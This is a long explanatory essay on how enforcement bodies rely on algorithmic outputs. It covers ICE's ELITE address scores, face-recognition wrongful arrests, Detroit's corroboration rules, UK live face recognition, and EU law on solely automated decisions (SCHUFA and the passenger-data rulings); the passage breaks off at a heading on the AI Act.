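Suppose an apartment complex has 200 residents and 20 pins, each with a score of 60. If the scores are accurate, officers can expect 12 of the 20 people to live there. If the errors are also independent, the chance that at least eight of them live there is about 98%. A house with one pin and a score of 95 can lead to at most one arrest. A team under pressure to make arrests would choose the complex, although each address in it has a 40% chance of being wrong.

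If a quarter of the people with pins are citizens or lawful residents, ICE could lawfully deport only nine of the expected 12. Officers who wait outside and stop residents at random would then have a 4.5% chance, each time, of stopping one of those nine. The complex is a promising place to look, but living there is almost no evidence that a particular person can be deported.

All of this assumes that leads scored 60 are right 60% of the time. The judge in Oregon pointed to testimony that ELITE's leads were, "generally speaking", "not accurate". If leads scored 60 are right only 30% of the time, officers should expect six of the 20 to be right, and the complex might still look better than any single house.

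The law gives officers another reason to work by area. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest* points out that a score would not normally persuade a judge to issue a warrant to enter a home. Officers can instead wait on pavements and in car parks, where people have less legal protection and where officers are likely to meet neighbours as well as targets. In January Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, defended asking people near a target to prove who they were as part of "targeted enforcement". Elie Honig, a former federal prosecutor, replied that standing near an ICE operation hardly suggests that someone is in the country illegally.

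### Who must make each decision

The decisions that the law regulates closely come after an officer finds a person on the map. There are several, and different people have to make them.

| Decision | Who must make it | Main legal condition |
|---|---|---|
| Search a home | A judge, unless a resident consents or there is an emergency | Probable cause tied to that place |
| Stop a person | The officer on the spot | Reasonable suspicion about that person |
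| Arrest a person | A supervisor, who issues an administrative warrant; without a warrant, the arresting officer | Probable cause that the person is in the country unlawfully; without a warrant, also that the person is likely to escape before officers can get one |
| Detain the person | An ICE officer at first; in many cases an immigration judge can review the decision | Danger and risk of flight, unless a statute makes detention mandatory |
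| Remove the person | Usually an immigration judge; in some fast-track cases an immigration officer | A finding that immigration law allows removal |

ICE issues its own administrative warrants, and immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so in an ordinary case nobody outside the executive branch might look at the evidence until the arrested person goes to federal court.

An address score doesn't meet any of these conditions. It can help an officer find someone for whom a supervisor has already issued a warrant, which is the use that best fits DHS's description. When officers instead choose an area first and identify people afterwards, the officer on the spot has to find grounds for suspicion, establish probable cause and assess the risk of escape within a few minutes.

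A wrong address can lead officers into the wrong home even when they are looking for a particular person. CBS News' *ICE agents can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon* reported that a witness at a February 2026 hearing described a video she had taken of two armed agents bursting into a bedroom to look for someone who did not live there. It is not known whether that address came from ELITE.

### The raid in Woodburn

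On 30 October 2025, starting at about 5 am, federal officers stopped farmworkers on their way to work in and around Woodburn, a heavily Latino city in Oregon. They arrested more than 30 people. Lawyers for one of them, a woman identified in court papers as M-J-M-A-, filed a petition that day, and her case became the main public source on how ICE uses ELITE.

According to the testimony, a team went to an apartment complex because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. In a group chat, one officer called the complex "target rich" because several vehicles there belonged to people with a criminal or immigration nexus. Officers read out number plates at random to a colleague, who checked them against a database. When a man got into a white van, they found that its registered owner was on a target list. They followed the van, in which M-J-M-A- was a passenger, and stopped it without confirming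 that the driver was the owner.

The team later said it had suspected smuggling or trafficking, an explanation the judge called unfounded and pretextual. One agent testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

It is uncertain how much ELITE contributed to this stop. JB described the app as "kind of like Google Maps" and said agents used it to find areas with many targets, but the reported testimony does not establish that the Portland office relied on it to pick the complex. The judge concluded that officers had chosen Woodburn and similar towns because many agricultural workers lived there, which they could have known without any software. Number-plate checks then led them to the van.

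People acted at every step, so ICE's officers were in the loop by the do-nothing test. But nobody had selected M-J-M-A-. Officers in Woodburn picked a place and then a vehicle, and arrested her when she happened to be in it, whereas in Gaza, by Israeli officers' account, Lavender picked individuals and an officer approved each name. Since the officers in Woodburn did not start from M-J-M-A-'s name, checking every name on ELITE's map would not have protected her.

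Release after an arrest depended heavily on access to a lawyer. Immigration lawyers reached only five of the more than 30 people arrested that morning, and all five were released after their detentions were declared unlawful, according to OPB's *Five farmworkers released after Woodburn ICE detentions deemed unlawful* (2025). These five may not be typical, but their releases suggest that other arrests from that morning might also have been found unlawful. In *Petitioner's Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), M-J-M-A-'s lawyers, Manning, Hellgren and Cunnings, say that ICE gave them about ten minutes with her. When they asked for ten more, an officer allowed sixty seconds. ICE then moved her to Tacoma, in Washington state.

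### What the court ordered, and what ICE did next

The case grew into a class action against warrantless arrests across Oregon. Judge Mustafa Kasubhai granted a preliminary injunction on 4 February 2026 and explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*, ICE may not make a warrantless immigration arrest in Oregon unless the arresting officer first finds probable cause that that individual is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. ICE must also document such arrests and report them every 30 days.

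ICE denied that it had a practice of unlawful arrests. According to Dinan (2026), the judge answered that officers had asked too few questions to have made an individual determination. Government lawyers also relied on a January memo in which Todd Lyons, the acting head of ICE, told officers to assess and record the likelihood of escape. The memo also widened the grounds on which officers could find that escape was likely. The government appealed in April.

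The court did not decide whether ICE may use ELITE, and the injunction doesn't restrict the software, but the ruling's reasoning is relevant to the address score. Under ICE's own policy, officers judging the risk of escape were supposed to consider a person's ties to the community, such as a home, a family or a job. A high score is evidence that someone has a settled home where officers could return with a warrant. So the higher the score, the weaker the case for arresting the person there without one. The score isn't conclusive, since people may leave home once they learn that ICE is looking for them.

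Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley* records that on 2 November the judge found ICE had "consistently failed to follow" the injunction. One officer had written that agents recognised a passenger before stopping a vehicle and already held a warrant for him. In court the officer admitted that he had not known who the man was and had no warrant at the time. He had copied much of the account from a report about the driver. He called this an oversight, but the judge found that he had lied, according to IBTimes UK's *Federal Judge Rules ICE Agents Are 'Willing to Lie'*.

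The government had counted 13 arrests without a proper warrant in about six months, but the judge found significantly more. According to OPB's *This is sloppy work* (2026), reports of different arrests used nearly identical wording to say that officers knew of no community ties, which he called "sloppy work". He ordered ICE to hand over its arrest documents and body-camera footage from 1 September onwards. He also withdrew the usual presumption that officials had done their duty properly.

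These findings weaken any assurance based on ICE's paperwork. If an officer can copy a finding about escape from one report to the next, the finished form does not show that anyone considered the question. Body-camera footage is better evidence because it would show what officers asked and when they identified the person.

### What depends on "a principal basis"

Federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use. Under a Trump administration memorandum, a use of AI is *high-impact* if an agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that many law-enforcement uses meet this definition, but agency officials can determine that a particular use does not.

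The required safeguards depend on that determination. An agency using high-impact AI must assess its likely effects, monitor it for harm, set up a fail-safe and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. DHS decided that ELITE was not high-impact, so the memorandum requires none of these safeguards for it. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 46 active uses at DHS that officials had removed from the high-impact category in the same way, and 51 that they had left in it.

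DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* gives two reasons for the decision on ELITE. The first is that the AI's outputs are "limited to normalized address data", meaning addresses in a standard format. The second is that officers review and validate those outputs as part of a full investigation before they act.

The first reason may be correct for the language models, which only extract addresses from documents. But officers in the field also use the map, the scores and the area selection, so the classification depends on how much of ELITE counts as the AI system. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons leaves open a similar question about software that nominates targets. In both cases, officials can keep a tool out of the stricter category by describing it narrowly.

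Whether the second reason holds depends on which decision is meant. An address is rarely a principal basis for concluding that someone is in the country unlawfully, but it could easily be one for sending armed officers to a particular complex before dawn. DHS's entry refers to significant effects "on individuals", whereas the memorandum's definition refers to effects on rights or safety. An order to go to a complex names no individual, but it affects the rights of everyone officers stop there.

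One practical test is whether officers would have gone to the same place without the pins. JB's testimony suggests that for some operations they would not. The judge's view of why ICE went to Woodburn suggests they would have gone there anyway, and DHS could fairly cite it. But under the definition, the output need only be *a* principal basis, so an agency can't avoid it by showing that officers had other reasons too. Based on the testimony so far, I think DHS's classification is hard to defend for the tool as officers use it.

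ICE could strengthen its case with evidence of how officers review leads, such as how many they reject and how often they find the person at the address. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found no public information on ELITE's accuracy, its safeguards for human review or officer training. The ACLU says the inventory "appears to significantly understate" the tool's scope and power. Just Futures Law, an advocacy group, has sued for ICE's records on its Palantir tools, according to 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE*.

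As another safeguard, a federal law on computer matching can require agencies that combine their records to sign a formal agreement, notify the people concerned and let them check the data before anyone acts against them. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues could not establish whether the law covers ELITE. They found no public record of an agreement and no clear sign that ICE had notified anyone. Notice would let people correct an old address, but it would also warn people whom ICE may lawfully arrest.

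Palantir presents itself as a software supplier that processes data at its customers' direction. On that account, ICE decides whom to arrest, just as the Pentagon was responsible for the data behind the strike on Minab. ICE does make the arrests, but a supplier can have a large effect without deciding any individual case. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* includes an internal explanation in which the company counted some of its work for ICE among its "most impactful in the United States". The software lets officers select a whole area at once, and this design choice makes some kinds of operation much easier than others.

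### Mobile Fortify and the weight of a match

ICE's face-matching app, Mobile Fortify, shows that the high-impact label doesn't guarantee the safeguards. DHS accepts that the app is high-impact. ICE had been using it since May 2025, but when DHS published its inventory in January 2026, ICE had not finished an impact assessment or the plans for monitoring harm. The app also had no adequate fail-safe and no appeals process, FedScoop reported.

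People disagree about how much weight officers give a face match. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they would let an officer ignore evidence of citizenship, including a birth certificate. The campaign groups make a similar allegation about Mobile Fortify. Thompson's account is secondhand, and it conflicts with the DHS policy against enforcement based solely on a face match.

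The testimony from Woodburn describes a much less certain result. An officer photographed M-J-M-A- and the app returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned someone else. The court noted that only fingerprints would have established her identity. The officer plainly did not treat the match as definitive, and ICE detained her anyway, so her arrest is not an example of automation bias. The app gave the officer a reason for doubt, much as the alerts about old data reportedly did before the strike on Minab, but nothing in the procedure required anyone to let her go.

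### A risk assessment that stopped recommending release

ICE has long used a computerised risk assessment to help officers decide whether to keep someone in custody after an arrest. It rates the person's danger to others and risk of fleeing, then recommends what to do, though officers can depart from the recommendation. *Velesaca v. Decker*, a 2020 case in a federal court in New York, concerned allegations that ICE's New York office was detaining almost everyone it arrested. ICE had changed the assessment so that it no longer recommended release, even for people who posed little risk.

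Officers still made the decision after the change, and DHS could have called the tool advisory both before and after. But an officer who wanted to release a low-risk person now had to do so without a recommendation from the software to support it. The agency had decided the recommendation in advance for everyone, though the form still presented it as an individual assessment.

Officers and this tool both applied ICE's policy, so high agreement between them would not be evidence that officers were deferring to the machine. The override rate would measure how often officers were willing to depart from that policy.

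## Police face recognition and wrongful arrests

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify on a person standing in front of them, while police detectives more often use face recognition to identify someone from a picture, such as a frame from a shop's security video. In several American cases, the name the search returned became the main evidence for arresting an innocent person.

### How a search finds a suspect

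In a *one-to-many* search, an officer submits a picture (the probe image) of an unknown person. Software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with the numbers for every photograph in a database, and ranks the photographs by similarity. An examiner then checks the top of the ranking (the candidate list) for a match.

Unless someone has set a minimum score, face recognition software returns the closest faces it can find even if the offender has no photograph in the database, and those faces can look very convincing. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) point out in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* that searching an enormous database makes the examiner's task harder, because software can find closer lookalikes among millions of pictures than a person could in a small collection. Suppose one person in 100,000 resembles the offender closely enough to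 fool an examiner. A database of 50,000 people probably contains no such lookalike, but a database of ten million contains about 100.

Accuracy figures for face recognition software can leave out searches for people who aren't in the database. In one US government test that White and colleagues cite, leading algorithms put the right person in the top ten results for 80% to 97% of searches of 1.6 million police photographs, but everyone they searched for was in the database. Software has improved since then, but it still can't find someone whose photograph isn't in the database.

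Suppose detectives run 100 searches and the offender is in the database in 40 of them. If the software ranks the offender first in 95% of those 40, the top candidate is the offender 38 times and a lookalike 62 times. The seller could truthfully call this software 95% accurate, but a detective who pursued every top candidate would usually pursue the wrong person.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

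In 2018 a security camera caught a grainy image of a suspect in a theft from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A face recognition search flagged an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams as a likely match (Ed White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

Police then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with pictures of other men. The woman who viewed the line-up picked Williams, but she had not seen the theft and knew the suspect only from the shop's video.

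A detective used the match and the line-up to apply for an arrest warrant. Williams's later lawsuit alleged that the detective's omissions misled the magistrate into issuing the warrant without probable cause, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for thirty hours in a cell that Open Casebook's *Settlement Agreement in Williams v. City of Detroit* describes as overcrowded and dirty. The prosecutor later dismissed the case. Williams's arrest was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

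After the software produced a match, nobody added a new fact to the case against Williams, such as where he was at the time of the theft. The evidence only appeared to grow when the detective obtained an identification and then a magistrate's approval. The person who viewed the line-up compared the same video with a face that the software had selected because it resembled the video. The magistrate relied on the detective's account, and the arresting officers relied on the warrant. Similarly, the reviewers before the strike on Minab all relied on one outdated record.

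A line-up of this kind adds little, as the hypothetical searches show. Suppose detectives put each of the 100 top candidates in a line-up, and witnesses pick the offender 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, because the resemblance is so close. They would identify about 23 offenders and 31 innocent people. If the innocent suspects looked no more like the offender than the other people in the line-up did, witnesses might pick them only 10% of the time, making about six wrong identifications.

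The ACLU of Michigan says that every known wrongful arrest involving face recognition in Detroit resulted from a line-up built from a face match. There were three such arrests by 2024, and all three people were Black.

### A lead is not probable cause

Many American police forces, including the NYPD, treat a face match as a lead, not probable cause. In November 2026, Chad Meredith, a federal judge in Kentucky, wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

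The case concerns Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested in 2024 for check fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his complaint that, under the department's own policy, face recognition was only a source of leads. Meredith refused to dismiss the suit and held that, at this stage, the detective does not have qualified immunity, which often shields American officials from such claims. The ruling doesn't settle what the detective did, and other federal courts need not follow it.

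Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, makes a similar allegation against police in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles from her home. She says they ran the photo from a thief's fake identity card through Clearview AI, a commercial face search service, and used the match to get a warrant to arrest her for bank theft. US marshals arrested her in July 2025, and she spent more than five months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 December. According to her complaint, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, she had never been to North Dakota, and no bank witness had identified her.

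Police in neighbouring West Fargo reportedly reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report, adds that Lipps has a neck tattoo and the woman in the banks' footage did not. Fargo acknowledged errors in the investigation in March 2026. If Lipps's account is right, the two departments had the same software output but differed in what they required before acting on it.

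Some officers don't seem to have known that an arrest based on a face recognition match requires corroboration. In 2023 a casino's face recognition system in Reno, Nevada, wrongly matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger showed a police officer several identity documents, including a driving licence with his photograph. The officer's supervisor told him to make the arrest and check Killinger's fingerprints. This is a clear case of automation bias, because the officer had good evidence against the match and explained it away by speculating that Killinger had an accomplice at the agency that issues licences. He later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that he had none, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*.

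Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group on police accountability, had counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests in the United States by September 2026. The true number is probably higher, because a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition. Nate Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says officers sometimes deliberately avoid recording it. Garvie's count also covers only people known to be innocent. Killinger's lawyers allege thousands of unlawful arrests in Reno alone, but an arrest without probable cause is unlawful even if the police have the right person. Garvie's count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches American police run.

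### What Detroit now requires

Williams's lawsuit ended in June 2024 with $300,000 in compensation and new rules for Detroit's police. The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) sets out what police must do between a face recognition search and an arrest.

| Step | What Detroit's rules require |
|---|---|
| Search | A still image, and an investigation into homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion |
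| Lead | Agreement from two examiners and a supervisor, and a report on any weaknesses in the image |
| Line-up | Independent, reliable evidence that the suspect committed the crime, and a witness who saw the offender in person |
| Arrest or warrant | Further independent evidence beyond the match and the line-up, and written approval from two commanding officers |

Shoplifting, the crime in Williams's case, doesn't qualify for a search under these rules. The rules would also bar the woman who picked him out from viewing a line-up, because she had seen only the video.

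The officer running a line-up must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. The line-up may not include the image the search returned. But a different photograph of a lookalike would still look like the offender, so the requirement for evidence before the line-up probably does more to protect innocent people. If this evidence ruled out nine in ten innocent lookalikes and no offenders, the 31 wrong identifications in the hypothetical searches would fall to about three.

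Independent evidence, such as phone location data, DNA or a timeline of the suspect's movements, can contradict the match, whereas comparing the same two faces again rarely does. If Fargo's police had checked Lipps's bank records, as she says they should have, they could have learned that she was in Tennessee.

Each lead report must also state how many other photographs of the same person are in the database. This number can expose a weak match. If the database has five pictures of a man and the search returned only one, the missing four are a reason to doubt that he is the person in the probe image. The report must also warn that a result "will always be false" when the suspect has no photograph in the database.

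A settlement required Detroit's police to audit, within 180 days, every arrest or warrant since February 2017 that followed a face recognition lead, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. Officers who break the face recognition rules can be dismissed, and the court can enforce the settlement until June 2028.

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls these rules the best practices in the nation, but that judgment is about their content, not their effect. Known wrongful arrests are too rare to measure the effect. Three came to light in the six and a half years that the audit covers. At that rate, a two-year gap with no new case would happen by chance about 40% of the time, even if the rules achieved nothing. It would be better to compare the share of arrests backed by independent evidence before and after 2024. The audit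 was supposed to produce the pre-2024 figure.

### How well people check candidate lists

Police often point to the trained examiner who reviews the software's results before anyone acts on them. White and colleagues tested how well people do this job, using face recognition software and images from Australia's passport office. Each participant saw a photograph of an applicant and eight candidates that the software had selected from a database of more than a million. The participant had to pick out the applicant or say that none of the eight matched. Half the sets of eight included an older picture of the applicant.

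| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 48 students and members of the public | 47.6% |
| 24 passport officers who check such lists in their daily work | 48.1% |
| 7 specialist facial examiners | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "none of them" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists, slightly more often than the passport officers were. The comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because always saying no would never catch a fraudster, but it shows how often people chose the wrong face or missed the right one.

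Years of service made no measurable difference. An earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), also found that experience did not help. Officers in that study compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

The specialists did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. They missed the right face about as often as everyone else. Their advantage is encouraging for police use, because choosing the wrong face is the more dangerous mistake in an arrest. But there were only seven specialists, and even they were wrong on about three lists in ten. The 2015 study can't show whether their training made them better or whether people with a talent for faces had stayed in the job. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues recommend using tests to select staff.

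Some differences from police work may have made the experiment's task harder, and others easier. Participants had 18 seconds for each list, while a detective can take much longer. The two photographs of each adult were taken nearly ten years apart on average, and a third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. But passport photographs are far clearer than most security video.

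Detroit requires a second examiner, as does EU law for some uses of face recognition. This should catch some individual mistakes, but if a stranger closely resembles the suspect, both examiners may agree on the wrong person. In January 2026 British police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a database search linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. Choudhury spent nearly ten hours in custody, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

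### Live face recognition in Britain

British police also use face recognition live, on people walking past a camera. The software compares each passer-by with a watchlist, which in London contains about 17,000 people, and sends an alert only if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Nearby officers then have seconds to decide whether to stop the person.

The reported figures for live face recognition are much better than those for a detective's search, although it looks riskier because the decision is so quick. London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and made 962 arrests. It counted ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of alerts were false.

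Several features of the live system help to explain the difference. The software can return no match when nobody is similar enough, whereas a ranked search always returns a candidate. The watchlist is small, so it contains fewer lookalikes. It comes mainly from custody photographs, and according to The Straits Times' *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, images from security cameras are not accurate enough for it. Detroit's police had used a security camera image to search for Williams. An officer in the street can also look at the person and ask for identification, so most mistakes should be discovered within minutes. Lipps, by contrast, says that nobody interviewed her while she waited in a Tennessee jail.

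The quick check does not always go well. In February 2024 the system near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He had to show that the match was wrong, although the officers had little other evidence that it was right.

Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were Black. The sample is small, and the result depends partly on where police put the cameras, but the share is high enough to need an explanation. The Met says independent tests found no statistically significant bias in its software, but critics dispute that interpretation.

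Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. The Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in the 2020 Bridges case because the force's rules did not make clear whom officers could put on a watchlist or where they could use the cameras. The High Court found in April 2026 that the Met's revised policy solved these problems. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows live face recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect major events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear.

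The ruling covers where police may scan faces and whom they may look for. It offers officers little guidance on how much to rely on an alert. The judges did not decide whether officers treated Thompson properly. The policy they examined dates from September 2024, seven months after the stop, and the claimants did not argue that using the cameras was disproportionate.

In November 2026 the government promised a law on police use of face recognition and a new watchdog that could pause deployments. The watchdog might start with searches of stored images, the method that led to Choudhury's arrest. The data protection regulator audited five forces and found weaker compliance with data protection rules for these searches than for live face recognition.

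### The police case for the tool

Face recognition finds people officers would otherwise struggle to find. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports the Met's statement that its live cameras have led to more than 3,000 arrests in two years. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) puts the total at over 1,400 by October 2025, with more than 1,000 of those people charged or cautioned. In one case a camera picked out a convicted paedophile who was holding hands with an eight-year-old girl, and he went back to prison.

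These results are substantial, but arrests alone are a poor measure of them. Officers might have found some of the suspects by other means, and the government keeps no central record of the arrests or convictions that live face recognition produces. The Met also reports that crime fell by 10.5% during a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. The Met compared the area only with the same area a year earlier, so the cameras may have caused only part of the fall, or none of it.

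A face recognition search can also help clear an innocent person. The New York Times reported in 2022 that lawyers for Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man charged over a fatal car crash, had used Clearview to identify a passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat. The witness confirmed that Conlyn had not been driving, and prosecutors dropped the case. The match served its proper purpose as a lead to a witness, whose account provided the evidence about the crash.

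Requiring corroboration makes little extra work for police when a match is right and the offender has left other traces, since detectives would need that evidence for a trial anyway. When nothing else turns up, the requirement can keep police from acting on a correct match. West Fargo's police accepted that risk when they declined to seek charges against Lipps, and if the match had been right, a thief might have gone free.

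## When a score counts as a decision in European law

Detroit's police have to corroborate a face match because they settled a lawsuit. The European Union more generally restricts important decisions about people that a machine makes alone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers companies and most public bodies, while Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive covers police and prosecutors. Both apply to decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation can try to avoid them by having a person approve what the machine produces, though the EU's highest court made that harder in 2023.

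### What "solely automated" means

Article 22 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the example of the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Automated processing includes *profiling*, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements.

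An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

The police rule is narrower because it covers legal effects only if they are adverse, as an arrest would be. But it is also stricter, because a police force can't rely on a contract or the suspect's consent. The force needs a law that authorises the automated decision and gives the suspect at least a right to human intervention. Each EU country has to write the rule into its own law.

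Read literally, both articles follow the do-nothing test. A refusal that goes out unless a clerk objects is solely automated, but one that a clerk must click to send is not, even if the clerk clicks every time.

### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts whether people will repay loans by comparing them with groups of people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which factors it used or how much each one counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

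The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice held that the score counted as a decision, provided that the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The court found that all three conditions were met. The word "decision" was broad enough to include the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" if the score is too low.

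If the decision were the bank's refusal, a court would have to examine what the bank's clerk did before sending it. Treating the score as the decision means the clerk's behaviour matters only as evidence of how much the bank relies on the score. No clerk takes part in calculating it, so the calculation is always solely automated. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* gives the same reading of the judgment, that human involvement at the bank made no difference because the bank almost always followed the score.

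The Court's main reason was that treating only the bank's action as a decision would leave a gap in the law. Article 22 comes with a right to meaningful information about the logic behind a decision. SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank could not have provided it because SCHUFA had never told the bank how the score worked. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. An agency that claims trade secrecy has to show the material to a regulator or court, which then weighs the agency's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

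The judgment did not outlaw credit scores. Heuking's *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023), a German law firm's summary, explains that the Wiesbaden court still had to examine whether German law provided a valid exception. The court had already expressed serious doubts that it did, because the German statute regulates how companies use a score but not how an agency creates one.

The Court of Justice also left open how strong the reliance has to be. Agreement with the score in "almost all cases", like a low override rate, may only mean that the scores are good. The Court did not have to address this problem because the question from Wiesbaden assumed that the lender relied strongly on the score. A court that has to establish reliance itself needs better evidence.

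### Applying the test to a police risk score

Suppose a country allows police sergeants to impose a night curfew on people suspected of violence. A regional analysis centre scores each suspect from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to reoffend, and sends the score to the local force. The sergeants also have the case file and may depart from the score. The centre says it only advises.

A curfew has an adverse legal effect. The SCHUFA judgment interpreted Article 22, not the police rule, but the two are worded similarly enough that a court would probably reason the same way. If sergeants draw strongly on the score, the centre has made an automated decision about each suspect and needs a law that authorises this.

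Two forces use the centre's scores, and both have been told that 70 or more means "high risk". Each has 100 suspects in every band below.

| Score | Curfews imposed by the first force | Curfews imposed by the second force |
|---|---|---|
| 60–64 | 9 | 52 |
| 65–69 | 11 | 61 |
| 70–74 | 93 | 68 |
| 75–79 | 96 | 77 |

Suspects who score 69 and 71 should have very similar case files. In the first force, the share under curfew jumps from 11% to 93% at the threshold, which is hard to explain unless the "high risk" label determines who is put under curfew. In the second force, the share rises gradually, as one would expect if the sergeants were judging the files and the score reflected some of the same facts. They could also be giving the score itself some weight.

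A log of each sergeant's view before and after seeing the score would give more direct evidence about the second force. The centre will also sometimes discover that it used wrong data, such as another man's conviction. If the corrected score fell to 40 after the sergeant had imposed a curfew, it would help to know whether the sergeant lifted it. A form that requires written reasons for departing from the score, but none for following it, also pushes a busy sergeant towards following it.

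The suspect has none of these records. Under the GDPR an organisation must be able to show that it processes data lawfully, and the police directive contains a similar duty, so a police force should not benefit from having kept no records. Like the American phrase "a principal basis", the European test can be met even when there were reasons besides the machine's output, so the force could not escape it merely by showing that sergeants also read the file.

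The argument is weaker if the force calculates the scores itself. The Court of Justice was worried about a gap in legal protection that arises when three parties are involved and the one that decides does not know how the score works. A force with its own software cannot claim that it lacks this information, and the suspect can ask it for all of it. The suspect's lawyer would then probably do better to argue that the curfew itself was a solely automated decision because the sergeant's approval was a formality.

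### What the passenger-data judgment adds about human review

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to national police units, which automatically compare it with police databases and preset criteria for suspicious travel. Unlike Article 22, the directive makes human review compulsory. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* notes that officials must review each positive match individually and "by non-automated means".

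A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the scheme. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive but read it narrowly, limiting the powers to what is strictly necessary.

According to the judgment, human reviewers in 2018 and 2019 rejected the automated comparison's result for at least five of every six people it flagged. The review was therefore more than a formality, since a formality would have confirmed nearly every flag. The figure also means that the automated comparison was very inaccurate on its own, and that a country with careless reviewers would have passed on several wrongly flagged passengers for each genuine suspect.

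*A Directive altered beyond recognition* describes the Court's requirement that countries set clear and precise criteria by which officials can check whether a match is valid. An official who only glances at a match and agrees with it would not meet this requirement, because the review has to test the match against those criteria. Passengers must also be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court.

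The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human involvement. Patrick Breyer's *Court ruling on passenger data*, a politician's press statement, presents this as a ban on using any "black box" machine learning to assign risk values. Breyer's reading is somewhat broader than the holding, because a model that engineers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria. But it has good support in the Court's reasoning, because the Court was also concerned that nobody might be able to explain why a program had flagged a passenger, and a frozen model can be just as hard to explain.

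### The AI Act: from "solely" to "materially influencing"

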